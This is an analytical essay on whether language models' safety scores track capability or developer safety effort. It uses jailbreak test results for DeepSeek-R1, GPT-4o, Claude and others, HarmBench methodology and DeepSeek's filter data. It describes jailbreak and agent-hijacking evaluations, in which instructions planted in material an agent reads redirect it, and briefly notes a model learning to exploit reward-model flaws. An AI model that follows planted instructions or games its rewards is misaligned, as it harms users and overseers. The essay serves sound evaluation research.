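# Highly capable AI models with light safety tuning: do safety scores follow capability or developer effort?

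## What these cases can and cannot show

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on enormous collections of text, some of which deals with weapons, fraud and hacking. Most developers therefore train their models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and many add filters around the model. Companies, universities and government bodies test these protections by sending a model harmful requests and counting how many it answers. Other tests measure capability, or how well a model performs tasks such as mathematics, coding and science, usually on benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with agreed scoring).

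A good result on capability tests does not guarantee a good result on safety tests. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The models were only loosely matched in capability, since the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, but one of the American models performed about as well as the DeepSeek model.

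American flagship models also differ in how well they resist attacks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks against current models in July 2026 and counted those that worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area of serious harm, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They found 63 against xAI's Grok 4.5, 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

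Some models may well have scored low because their developers gave them light safety tuning, meaning little training in how to handle harmful requests relative to comparable models. Capability may have had little to do with it. But the low scorers often differ from the high scorers in other ways too. Some are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Some run without filters, and some come from developers who put most of their training into step-by-step reasoning. The testers also did not all run the same test.

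### Where refusals come from

A developer first trains a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Safety tuning is further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, describes the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they collect attacks that succeed against the model and train it to handle them properly. This work is never finished, because it needs specific examples of failure and attackers keep finding new ones. Developer effort here covers data, testing, filters and fixes after release, as well as the original training run.

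The standard for success in safety tuning has also changed. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the approach behind GPT-5, which rewards the model for being as helpful as it safely can be and penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity. The model may then give a safe partial answer where an older model would have refused outright. In OpenAI's comparison with its earlier o3 model, GPT-5 did better on requests that could have an innocent or a harmful purpose, and its remaining failures were less severe. A test that counted every answer as a failure would not measure this improvement and could rank the two models wrongly.

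Refusal behaviour trained into the weights is a model-level safeguard. System-level safeguards sit around the model, such as a filter on inputs or outputs, a second model that reviews answers, or a standing instruction that the developer places before every conversation. (Some researchers class standing instructions as model-level, but a developer can add or remove one without retraining.) The distinction matters for open-weight models because anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but can leave out the filters. A test of one company's bare weights against another company's hosted product may therefore be comparing a model alone with a model plus several layers of protection.

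### Turning refusals into a number

Testers can make a harmful request directly, without disguising it, or use a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. They usually summarize the results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks, or of harmful requests under attack, that produce the forbidden result. If 40 of 50 requests succeed, the ASR is 80%.

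Many tests draw their requests from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection created because earlier papers had each used their own set-up and nobody could compare the results. It has 510 harmful behaviours, of which 110 involve images and 400 are text only. The text behaviours fall into 7 categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities, and general harm, which covers the rest. For each behaviour, the tester generates attacks, collects the model's answers and passes them to a classifier, a separate model trained to judge whether an answer exhibits the behaviour.

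HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model attempts the harmful task, even if the malicious code it writes does not work. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to keep capability out of the safety score, since otherwise an incompetent model would look safe. The copyright items are an exception, because the classifier requires the protected text itself. Success rates on these items rose for the largest models, probably because the smaller ones could not reproduce the text even when they did not refuse.

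The same model can rank at the top for safety if it is tested only with direct requests, and at the bottom if it is tested only with jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 100% of direct harmful requests, but that the jailbreaks it tested succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

Agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a file system to carry out tasks, need a separate test. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads so that it does the attacker's task instead of the user's. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes scenarios that each pair a legitimate task with a planted one, and the hijack succeeds if the agent completes the planted one. When CAISI ran such scenarios on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time,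 while attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed for that model worked 81% of the time. In a further test of the same model on five planted tasks, allowing 25 attempts at each instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

Attack success rates from different laboratories should be compared with caution. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two such rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each estimates its quantity well. Rates based on different numbers of attempts fail the first condition. If a model answers a request harmfully 1% of the time, a tester who tries 392 times, as one published study in effect did, has about a 98% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, while a tester who tries once will almost certainly report a refusal.

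Judges can break the second condition even when everything else matches. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two systems are equally vulnerable, with a true rate of 50% each, and the judge is right about 80% of the time on both. The expected scores are still 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to make different kinds of mistake on the two systems. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of the answer could also change success rates by up to 30% under the simple text-matching judges used in earlier work. These effects could easily account for a gap of ten or twenty points between separate studies, but they would not turn 8% into 94% when one team runs one test on all the models.

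### The missing variable

Suppose the measurements are sound. There is still the question of what a pattern across models would mean. Let S be a model's safety score (higher is safer), C its capability and E the effort its developer put into safety, and suppose that

S = a + bC + gE

Here a is a baseline, b is how much one more unit of capability adds to the score when effort stays fixed, and g is how much one more unit of effort adds when capability stays fixed. Capability has benchmarks, but effort has no agreed unit and outsiders rarely see much of it, so the obvious approach is to plot the score S against capability C and fit a line.

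The slope of that line is Cov(C,S)/Var(C), where the covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together and the variance, Var, measures how widely one of them is spread. Substituting the equation for S gives Cov(C,S) = b·Var(C) + g·Cov(C,E). Dividing by Var(C), the fitted slope comes out as

b + g·Cov(C,E)/Var(C)

The analyst wanted to estimate b but got b plus an extra term, which econometricians call omitted-variable bias. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives its general form as the effect of the missing variable multiplied by the slope that links it to the variable the analyst kept. The missing variable here is effort, which is a confounder, a factor that creates or hides a correlation between the things being compared, for example by affecting both. The extra term is zero only if effort doesn't affect the score or is uncorrelated with capability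 across models.

An invented example shows how bad this can get.

| Model | Capability | Effort | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 4 | 40 |
| 3 | 70 | 6 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 8 | 80 |
| 5 | 80 | 1 | 10 |

In every row the score is 10 times effort, so g is 10 and b, the effect of capability, is zero. Yet among models 1 to 4, effort rises by 2 units for every 10 points of capability, so Cov(C,E)/Var(C) is 0.2 and the fitted slope is 0 + 10 × 0.2 = 2. The correlation between capability and safety score is 1.00, and anyone looking at the plot would conclude that capability makes models safer.

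An analyst who had only these four models could not separate the effect of capability from that of effort, even by measuring effort. The two rise together across the four models, so the rule S = 2C − 80 fits exactly as well as S = 10E. Model 5 distinguishes the two rules, because the capability rule predicts a score of 80 for it and the actual score is 10. With model 5 in the sample, the correlation falls to about 0.35 and the slope to about 0.76. Capable models with poor safety scores attract so much interest because capability and effort diverge in them. One such case reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, since the slope is still above zero even though capability has no effect on the scores.

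Capability and effort probably do go together in practice, since a company that can afford to train a leading model can also afford a team to attack it before release. Capability can also lead to effort more directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that several developers applied stronger safeguards in 2025 after new models triggered early warnings about dangerous abilities, or after they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. In these cases capability is a cause of effort, so the extra term in the slope is partly an indirect effect of capability. A regulator who wants to know whether more capable models tend to arrive with better protection may want the whole slope, but b is needed to tell whether capability by itself makes a model harder to misuse.

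### How close these cases come to an experiment

The clean way to find g would be to take identical models, randomly assign their developers different amounts of safety work, and test the results. Nobody is going to do that with frontier models. Public health researchers face the same difficulty with taxes and motorways, so they look for natural experiments, which are situations they did not arrange where one factor varies while others stay nearly the same. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Scotland's minimum price for alcohol, introduced in 2018. Researchers compared deaths and hospital admissions there with those in England, which had no minimum price. The method depends on the event dividing people into groups that are otherwise similar.

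Researchers disagree about how closely a natural experiment must resemble a randomised one. *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* (de Vocht, Katikireddi and colleagues, 2021) argues that causal claims from such studies rest heavily on the assumption that exposure was as good as random. Whatever decided who got the treatment must not result from the outcome, and it must be independent of the outcome's other causes. The paper's model case is John Snow's study of cholera in nineteenth-century London, where two companies supplied water to houses in the same area in an essentially random pattern and only one had moved its intake upstream. Craig and colleagues prefer a broader definition because "as-if random" is hard to define precisely, and they treat as-if random exposure as one end of a spectrum.

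AI models sit some way from that end because developers choose their own level of effort. *Natural Experiments*, an overview of the method in public health, describes this problem as selective exposure, meaning that those who get the treatment differ from those who do not in ways that bear on the outcome. A developer that spends little on safety may also release its weights, serve different customers, work under different laws or rush to market. Any of these could affect the score apart from safety tuning. If model 5 in the table were also the only open-weight model of the five, the table would not show which difference had lowered its score. Test results can also change a developer's effort, as when it adds filters because an outside test went badly.

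Comparing the same model before and after a change bears more directly on developer effort than ranking rival companies does. In some cases, a developer adds safeguards to a model already on sale, and testers run the same requests before and after. In others, someone retrains a published model but leaves the architecture and most of the learned knowledge alone. Both designs remove most of the differences between companies from the comparison. They still have weaknesses, because the developer may have changed more than it announced and there is usually no control group.

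### Three different claims

It is easy to slide from one bad result to a general theory, and three claims in particular tend to run together.

The modest claim is that capability is *not sufficient* for a high safety score. One counterexample is enough to establish this, provided that the test was sound and the model was capable. R1-0528 is a fair counterexample, though how close it was to its American rivals in capability is debatable. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are clearer counterexamples because both were their companies' flagships when Timm and colleagues tested them.

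Showing that effort causes the score, which is a claim about g, requires a comparison in which effort changes and other things stay the same. Mazeika and colleagues made a small-scale comparison of this kind by training an open model with 7 billion parameters against a pool of attacks that they kept updating as the model learned. The training took 16 hours on one machine with eight processors. A strong automated attack then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two versions of Meta's Llama 2, previously the most robust models against it. The retrained model also resisted every attack better than a similar model built from the same starting point without the extra training. It scored 6.0 on a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for a comparable model, so the gain in safety did not come from severely degrading the model. The improvement was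 smaller for attacks unlike the one used in training.

This is good evidence that certain kinds of safety work can raise certain kinds of scores. It does not show whether a lack of such work explains any given low score at DeepSeek or xAI.

The claim that *capability has no effect* is the strongest of the three, because it requires b to be zero. A capable model with a terrible safety score does not show this, since capability might help somewhat but be outweighed by very low developer effort. Capability might also have opposing effects, making a model better at recognising a disguised request but also better at following one that would confuse a weaker model.

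The closest evidence in HarmBench concerns model size, which is only a rough stand-in for capability. Across six model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters, Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation within a family between size and resistance to attack, but large differences between families. They concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) summarises later work that complicates this conclusion. A test of 63 small models also found large differences between families, but in one family a model with 1.6 billion parameters was about four times easier to attack with direct requests than its sibling with 12 billion. Another study found most small models weaker than large ones, with safety tracking size more closely under jailbreaks than under direct requests. Small models are far from the frontier, but a flat statement that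 b is zero still looks hard to defend.

### Reading effort off the score

The phrase "light safety tuning" can also mislead. In January 2025, Cisco researchers reported a 100% attack success rate against DeepSeek-R1, and the company suggested that the model's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice president, went further in remarks to WIRED, quoted in TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking*. He thought the result pointed to a trade-off in which "the investment has perhaps not gone into" safety and security.

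DeepSeek may have invested little in safety for R1, but that low investment was inferred from the model's safety score and then used to explain the same score. Cisco's post gives a reported cost of about $6 million for training R1, with no breakdown for safety work.

The invented models show the problem with this circular reasoning. Suppose nobody has measured the effort behind model 5. Under the rule S = 10E, its score of 10 implies an effort of 1. A different rule, S = 0.2C + 9E − 8, in which capability does help, gives models 1 to 4 exactly the scores in the table and implies an effort of about 0.2 for model 5. Both rules then fit all five models perfectly. Only model 5 could have distinguished between them, and it can't do so when its effort is inferred from its score.

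Testing whether safety scores follow developer effort requires a measure of effort that does not depend on those scores, such as a record of the safety work done before release. But a missing record is weak evidence that the work was not done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. A company that publishes nothing may have done little safety work, or it may have done the work without disclosing it.

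## Cisco's jailbreak test of DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics, coding and science, and anyone could download it. It reportedly cost a small fraction of the usual amount to train. On 31 January, Cisco published a safety test of R1 by researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought. R1 failed on all 50 harmful prompts. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*.

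### Fifty prompts and six models

The team drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench's 400 text behaviours and used an automated algorithm to try to jailbreak six models with them. A prompt counted as a success if the algorithm found a jailbreak for it. Software detected refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks. The team set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to 0 so that repeating the test should give much the same results. Cisco called this the most conservative setting, but it does not itself protect against jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

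ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* gives an attack success rate for every model, but its figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems wrong. It reports 26%, the same as for o1-preview, while Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reports 36%. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* supports the higher figure, since it puts every model except R1 and o1 between 36% and 96%. ITPro's own breakdown also supports 36%, with attacks on Claude working for 87.5% of cybercrime prompts and about 26% of the rest. Seven successes on eight cybercrime prompts and 11 on the other 42 would give those rates, for a total of 18 out of 50, or 36%.

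| Model | Successful attacks (of 50) | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 48 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 32 | 64% | 49–77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

The intervals show how much the random choice of prompts could have affected each result. The usual formula for a success rate p on n prompts, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails for R1 because the interval has no width when p = 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against using this formula on small AI tests, partly for this reason. The table uses the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method, which finds the true rates compatible with the result. If R1's true rate were L, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be L⁵⁰. Setting that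 equal to 2.5% gives the lower limit, L = 0.025^(1/50), or about 0.929. Bowyer and colleagues generally prefer the Wilson interval because the exact one tends to be too wide, but the Wilson lower limit for R1 is also about 0.929.

The difference between R1 and Llama is not statistically significant. Assuming that Cisco used the same 50 prompts throughout, the two models differed on only two of them. If they were equally vulnerable, both disagreements would favour the same model 50% of the time. GPT-4o differed from R1 on seven prompts, all in GPT-4o's favour. If those two models were equally vulnerable, all seven disagreements would favour the same model only 1.6% of the time. GPT-4o was therefore probably a little more resistant than R1, although their intervals overlap slightly. R1's and Llama's results are both very far from o1-preview's. The gap of five prompts between o1-preview and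 Claude is too small to rank them.

These calculations describe how these models would probably fare on more HarmBench prompts under the same algorithm, but not under a different attack or grading method.

### Cisco's commercial interest

Cisco sells AI Defense, a security product for AI systems, and the team used a method similar to the one the product uses for testing. In the same post, Cisco recommended that companies use third-party guardrails. Cisco stood to gain from alarming results, so readers had reason to be wary.

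That interest would tend to push every model's rate up. It doesn't easily explain why o1-preview came out at 26%, or why Cisco would make R1 look worse than Claude. Cisco named its benchmark, sample size, temperature setting and measure of success, but did not publish the algorithm, the 50 prompts or the number of attempts per prompt. Outsiders could therefore check the general finding with their own attacks, but could not repeat the test.

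Cisco doesn't say how it handled requests for copyrighted material, which may affect the scores. These make up a quarter of HarmBench's text behaviours, according to the breakdown in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek and GPT Series Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Wu, Li and Ni, 2025), so a random sample of 50 should contain about 12. HarmBench counts them as successes only if the model produces the protected text itself, so it would be surprising if R1 had succeeded every time. Cisco may have left them out, since its summary mentions six categories of harm and HarmBench has seven. Or it may have counted any affirmative answer as a success, in which case the 100% would measure willingness more than harm done.

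Cisco researchers Conley and Chang (2026) have since warned, in *Proprietary Problems*, that a success rate like this one, based on single-message attacks, may not be enough to base security decisions on. When they also attacked models over several turns of conversation, the ranking changed.

### Other tests of R1 in early 2025

Other security companies reached similar conclusions within days. Fortune (2025) reported that Kela called R1 "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT. Adversa AI got R1 to give instructions for explosives and for hacking government databases, according to Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers*. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) names Chatterbox Labs as another company with similar conclusions. These firms also work in security, so their agreement does little to answer the objection about Cisco's motives.

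University researchers, some of whom also had industry ties, produced more detailed results. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) gave both models 1,260 unsafe prompts, spread evenly over 14 kinds of harm and a range of writing styles. They tested o3-mini before its release, using access from an OpenAI early-access programme. R1 gave 151 unsafe answers (12%) and o3-mini gave 15 (1.2%). R1's unsafe answers were also more severe and more clearly unsafe.

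Arrieta and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, much smaller than the full 671-billion-parameter model, and ran it on their own server with no filter. OpenAI's system blocked 565 of the prompts (44.8%), apparently before they reached o3-mini, and the researchers counted these as safe. Of the 695 prompts that got through, 15 (2.2%) led to unsafe answers. That is still well below R1's 12%, but the filter had probably removed many of the most blatant requests, so these results can't show how o3-mini would have done without it.

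GPT-4o's results illustrate how little these percentages mean outside their own tests. In earlier work by the same group, the automatic judge marked 79 of its answers to the same 1,260 prompts as unsafe, or about 6%. Cisco's attack succeeded against GPT-4o 86% of the time.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a broad study of R1's behaviour, shows how much of such a gap can come from the attack. It tested four models on 200 HarmBench requests, excluding copyright items, first directly and then inside jailbreaks that R1 had written.

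| Model | Harmful answers to direct requests | Harmful answers under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 0.5% | 73.0% |

Gemma refused all but one of the direct requests and then did no better than R1 under attack.

The choice of harms and the language also matter. In the Thoughtology tests, R1 answered 58.8% of direct requests for misinformation but only 5.3% of those for harassment, so a different mix of harms would have changed its average considerably. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested R1 in Chinese and English with 3,100 cases written around Chinese rules for AI services. Averaged over the four main categories scored, R1 gave unsafe answers to about 22% of cases in Chinese and 62% in English. DeepSeek-V3,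 the company's general-purpose model, did so for about 9% and 13%.

Academic tests that used jailbreaks found success rates closer to Cisco's. Ying and colleagues found that attacks on R1 typically succeeded 80% to 95% of the time. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, measured rates of 73.9% for R1 and 56.6% for o3-mini on a public set of jailbreak prompts. Cisco Research part-funded that paper and employed two of its authors. Cisco's own rate for R1 was higher, probably in large part because its algorithm searched for a jailbreak for each prompt instead of using a fixed list.

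Even small technical choices can change the measured attack success rate. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (2025) reports that a Llama 2 model's rate was 2% with the standard instruction template (the fixed text that frames a user's message) and 0.3% without it. The studies also used different graders. Arrieta and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and then checked by hand the answers it had flagged or could not classify, the Thoughtology researchers used Meta's Llama Guard, and Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o.

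The HarmBench study by Wu and colleagues is harder to use. They tested only small versions of R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the text, they report that one attack's success rate on these models was often below 1%, but their table lists rates between 37% and 53%. They also attribute the results to R1's mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each word, but the small versions do not have that design.

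In the more reliable studies, R1 usually did worse than OpenAI's reasoning models and answered many plain harmful requests. These studies do not support treating Cisco's 100% attack success rate as a general property of R1.

### Cheap training or little attention

Cisco suspected that R1's cheap training methods had damaged its safety. These methods were reinforcement learning, self-checking through step-by-step reasoning, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). ITPro pointed out that no direct evidence linked them to the test result. A reader who commented under Cisco's post proposed a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little or no emphasis on safety in the first place, which would have left little for the training to damage.

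The two accounts make different predictions about a model that gets the same reasoning training plus thorough safety training. If the reasoning training itself weakens safety, that model should still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Cisco had no such model to test. The closest in its sample was o1-preview, which OpenAI had also trained to reason through reinforcement learning and which resisted attacks best of the six models. Reasoning training evidently doesn't have to leave a model as vulnerable as R1, but OpenAI may have either prevented the damage or repaired it afterwards.

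Comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3 looks more promising because the company built both on the same base model, but the results conflict. On direct requests, R1 did worse than V3 in both the Thoughtology tests and those of Ying and colleagues. The Thoughtology gap was widest for chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where R1 gave harmful responses 46.4% of the time and V3 3.6%. Under jailbreaks, Ying and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both found V3 weaker. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, jailbreaks succeeded 84.6% of the time against V3 and 73.9% against R1. R1's reasoning in those tests sometimes identified a danger, and its answer was then safer.

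Even a consistent gap between V3 and R1 would not show whether capability or developer effort explains it. The two models share a base model but had different later training. R1 could be weaker because reasoning training reduced its tendency to refuse, or because DeepSeek did less to train it to refuse in the first place.

The 70-billion-parameter version of R1 allows something closer to a before-and-after comparison, because DeepSeek made it by retraining Meta's Llama 3.3. Zhou and colleagues found that the share of safe responses fell from 52.9% to 46.0% on a broad set of harmful requests, and from 70.4% to 43.2% on tasks that misused a tool for running code. They concluded that distillation had harmed safety in every test, but in their own jailbreak results, attack success fell from 82.1% to 74.6%, an improvement.

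Some evidence therefore supports Cisco's mechanism, at least for plain harmful requests to a distilled model, but it does not rule out too little attention to safety as a cause. A developer that finds its new training has weakened refusals can add more safety training before release, so both causes may have contributed. Ying and colleagues combined the two when they suggested that safety had been neglected in V3's low-cost training, but they inferred the neglect from V3's poor results.

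### Llama and GPT-4o

Cisco's attack worked on 96% of prompts against Llama 3.1 405B and 86% against GPT-4o, even though Meta's 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models and OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o describe safety training and adversarial testing before release. Both models should have done much better if R1 scored badly because DeepSeek did little safety work.

This is a serious problem for any theory in which a developer's total effort determines its score, but it does not show that the effort was wasted. Cisco used a strong attack, which can push success rates towards 100% for both weakly and moderately protected models and hide the differences between them. It reported no rates for direct requests. The smaller Llama in the Thoughtology tests fits this pattern. It gave harmful answers to less than half as many direct requests as R1, but to slightly more than R1 under jailbreaks. Meta's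 work may have reduced harmful answers to direct requests while giving very little protection against jailbreaks.

Developers may also need to work on a particular area of safety to improve scores there. Claude resisted most of Cisco's prompts but apparently failed on seven of the eight about cybercrime. Eight prompts is a very small sample (the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 47% to nearly 100%), but the gap between cybercrime and the other prompts is wide enough to suggest uneven protection.

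OpenAI's two models are the hardest to explain if each developer is assigned a single level of effort. In the same test, attacks succeeded 26% of the time against o1-preview and 86% of the time against GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. OpenAI may have improved its safety training in those months, or o1-preview may have used its reasoning to recognise attacks. Filters could also have blocked some attacks. Cisco credited o1's resistance to its "model guardrails" but did not distinguish trained refusals from protections around the model. It also did not state whether the team tested R1 through DeepSeek's own service, which may have had filters, or ran the weights directly.

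Filters could also explain why, in tests by Ying and colleagues, jailbreaks that worked on R1 most of the time succeeded only 1.9% of the time against Hunyuan, a model that the Chinese company Tencent offers as a hosted service. Trained refusals may not last once an attacker can retrain the model. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) found them easy to remove from R1 and just as easy to remove from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outsiders could fine-tune.

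## DeepSeek's own safety report on R1

Cisco did not say whether its attacks on R1 had to get past a filter. DeepSeek has since tested the model with and without the filter on its own service. In September 2025, *Nature* published the company's paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a long supplement that includes a safety report. The paper was the first peer-reviewed study of the model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The supplement gives the scores from these tests, which also covered V3, and scores for four models from other companies.

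DeepSeek chose the tests, wrote many of the questions and picked the grader, so its favourable results warrant some caution. Several results are bad for R1, though, and DeepSeek had little reason to exaggerate those.

### The safety training R1 received

DeepSeek gave R1 some safety training, though *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* called the model's harmful answers unsurprising because it had not had "extensive safety training". The main text of DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a safety reward model, a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek built it from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and it scored R1's reasoning as well as its final answers. The supplement also lists 12,000 prompts on harmlessness among the roughly 160,000 that DeepSeek collected for reinforcement learning, or between 7% and 8%.

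DeepSeek used the safety rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. It had found that longer training against reward models could teach R1 to exploit their flaws. The earlier stage used 32 questions per step. If the final stage did too, those 400 steps used at most 12,800 questions, spread across mathematics, coding, general helpfulness and safety. This stage therefore probably left out most of the 12,000 safety prompts.

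R1 also learned from about 800,000 worked examples, including some that DeepSeek had used for V3. The published breakdown of these examples has no separate entry for safety. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an essay by an AI governance researcher, objects that DeepSeek gave detailed counts of its training questions but did not say where they came from.

These figures show that R1's safety training was brief. DeepSeek gives no matching figures for V3 or for its competitors, so it is unclear whether the training was light compared with that of similar models.

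### The filter on DeepSeek's service

DeepSeek calls its filter a risk control system. After each exchange, the system compares the user's message with a list of keywords common in ethical and safety matters and flags any conversation with a match. It then sends flagged conversations to V3, with instructions to judge R1's answer against eleven written standards. V3 writes an analysis and lists any standards the answer breaks. The system uses this review to decide whether to retract the exchange.

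The standards go beyond the harms in most safety tests, covering not only crime, self-harm and privacy but also profanity, earthquake predictions, risky investment advice and breaches of local policy. People who download R1 do not get this filter, and DeepSeek advises developers who offer the model to the public to build a similar one.

On HarmBench, the filter made a very large difference. The scores below are the percentage of responses that the grader judged safe.

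| Model | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.0 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning hidden | 58.0 | 96.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning shown | 35.0 | 89.3 |

DeepSeek tested the other companies' models with whatever protections those companies had put around them. They scored 84.0 (OpenAI's o1), 83.3 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 83.0 (Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B) and 72.7 (GPT-4o). R1 scored higher than all four with its filter and lower than all four without it. Its weights are the same in both cases, so capability cannot explain the difference between its two scores. The filter, which counts as developer effort, raised R1's score by 54 points when the grader could see the reasoning.

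A third of V3's own responses to the HarmBench requests were unsafe. But when V3 reviewed finished answers against written rules as part of the filter, very few unsafe ones got through, even when V3 had written them. V3 could evidently recognise most of these answers as harmful, so a lack of capability is not the main reason it gave unsafe answers as a chatbot.

### What the filter costs

DeepSeek counted every automatic refusal as safe on HarmBench, so those scores don't show whether filters make the model less helpful. Its in-house test separates refusals from helpful safe answers. DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics and translated them into English, which made 1,120 questions. GPT-4o classed each response as safe, unsafe or a rejection, and its labels matched those of human graders on more than 95% of a sample. For a jailbreak test, DeepSeek randomly combined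 these questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates.

| Model | Unsafe, direct | Refused, direct | Unsafe, jailbreak | Refused, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
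| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

On direct questions, the filter cut R1's unsafe answers by 16.7 percentage points and raised its refusals by 21.7. The share of safe, informative answers fell from 69.2% to 64.2%, so the filter also blocked some acceptable answers. Claude gave almost as few unsafe answers as R1 with its filter, and it refused only 3.6% of the questions.

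DeepSeek concluded that R1 alone has a "moderate level" of safety, comparable to GPT-4o's. The comparison is reasonable for direct questions, where the two models' unsafe rates differ by about three points. It also holds across 50 other languages, where R1 scored 74.2 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 75.2. But under jailbreaks, R1 was unsafe 85.9% of the time, compared with 30.4% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's filters may have lowered GPT-4o's rate, but V3 had no filters and its rate was still only 36.4%.

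The supplement also states that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on illegal and criminal behaviour. This is true only with the filter, which lowers the unsafe rate in that category to 6.6%. Without the filter, the rate is 28.9%, the highest of any model in the comparison.

R1 might do even worse in a real attack. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* calls the safety evaluation thorough but static, while malicious users look for new ways to get past safeguards. DeepSeek used fixed templates that did not adapt to R1's answers, whereas Cisco's search succeeded on every prompt.

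### The copyright defence

DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench score to the model's weak results on requests involving intellectual property, such as writing out the lyrics of a well-known song. It found that R1 was consistently strong in other areas. If so, the low score would be little evidence of how R1 handles requests about weapons or cybercrime.

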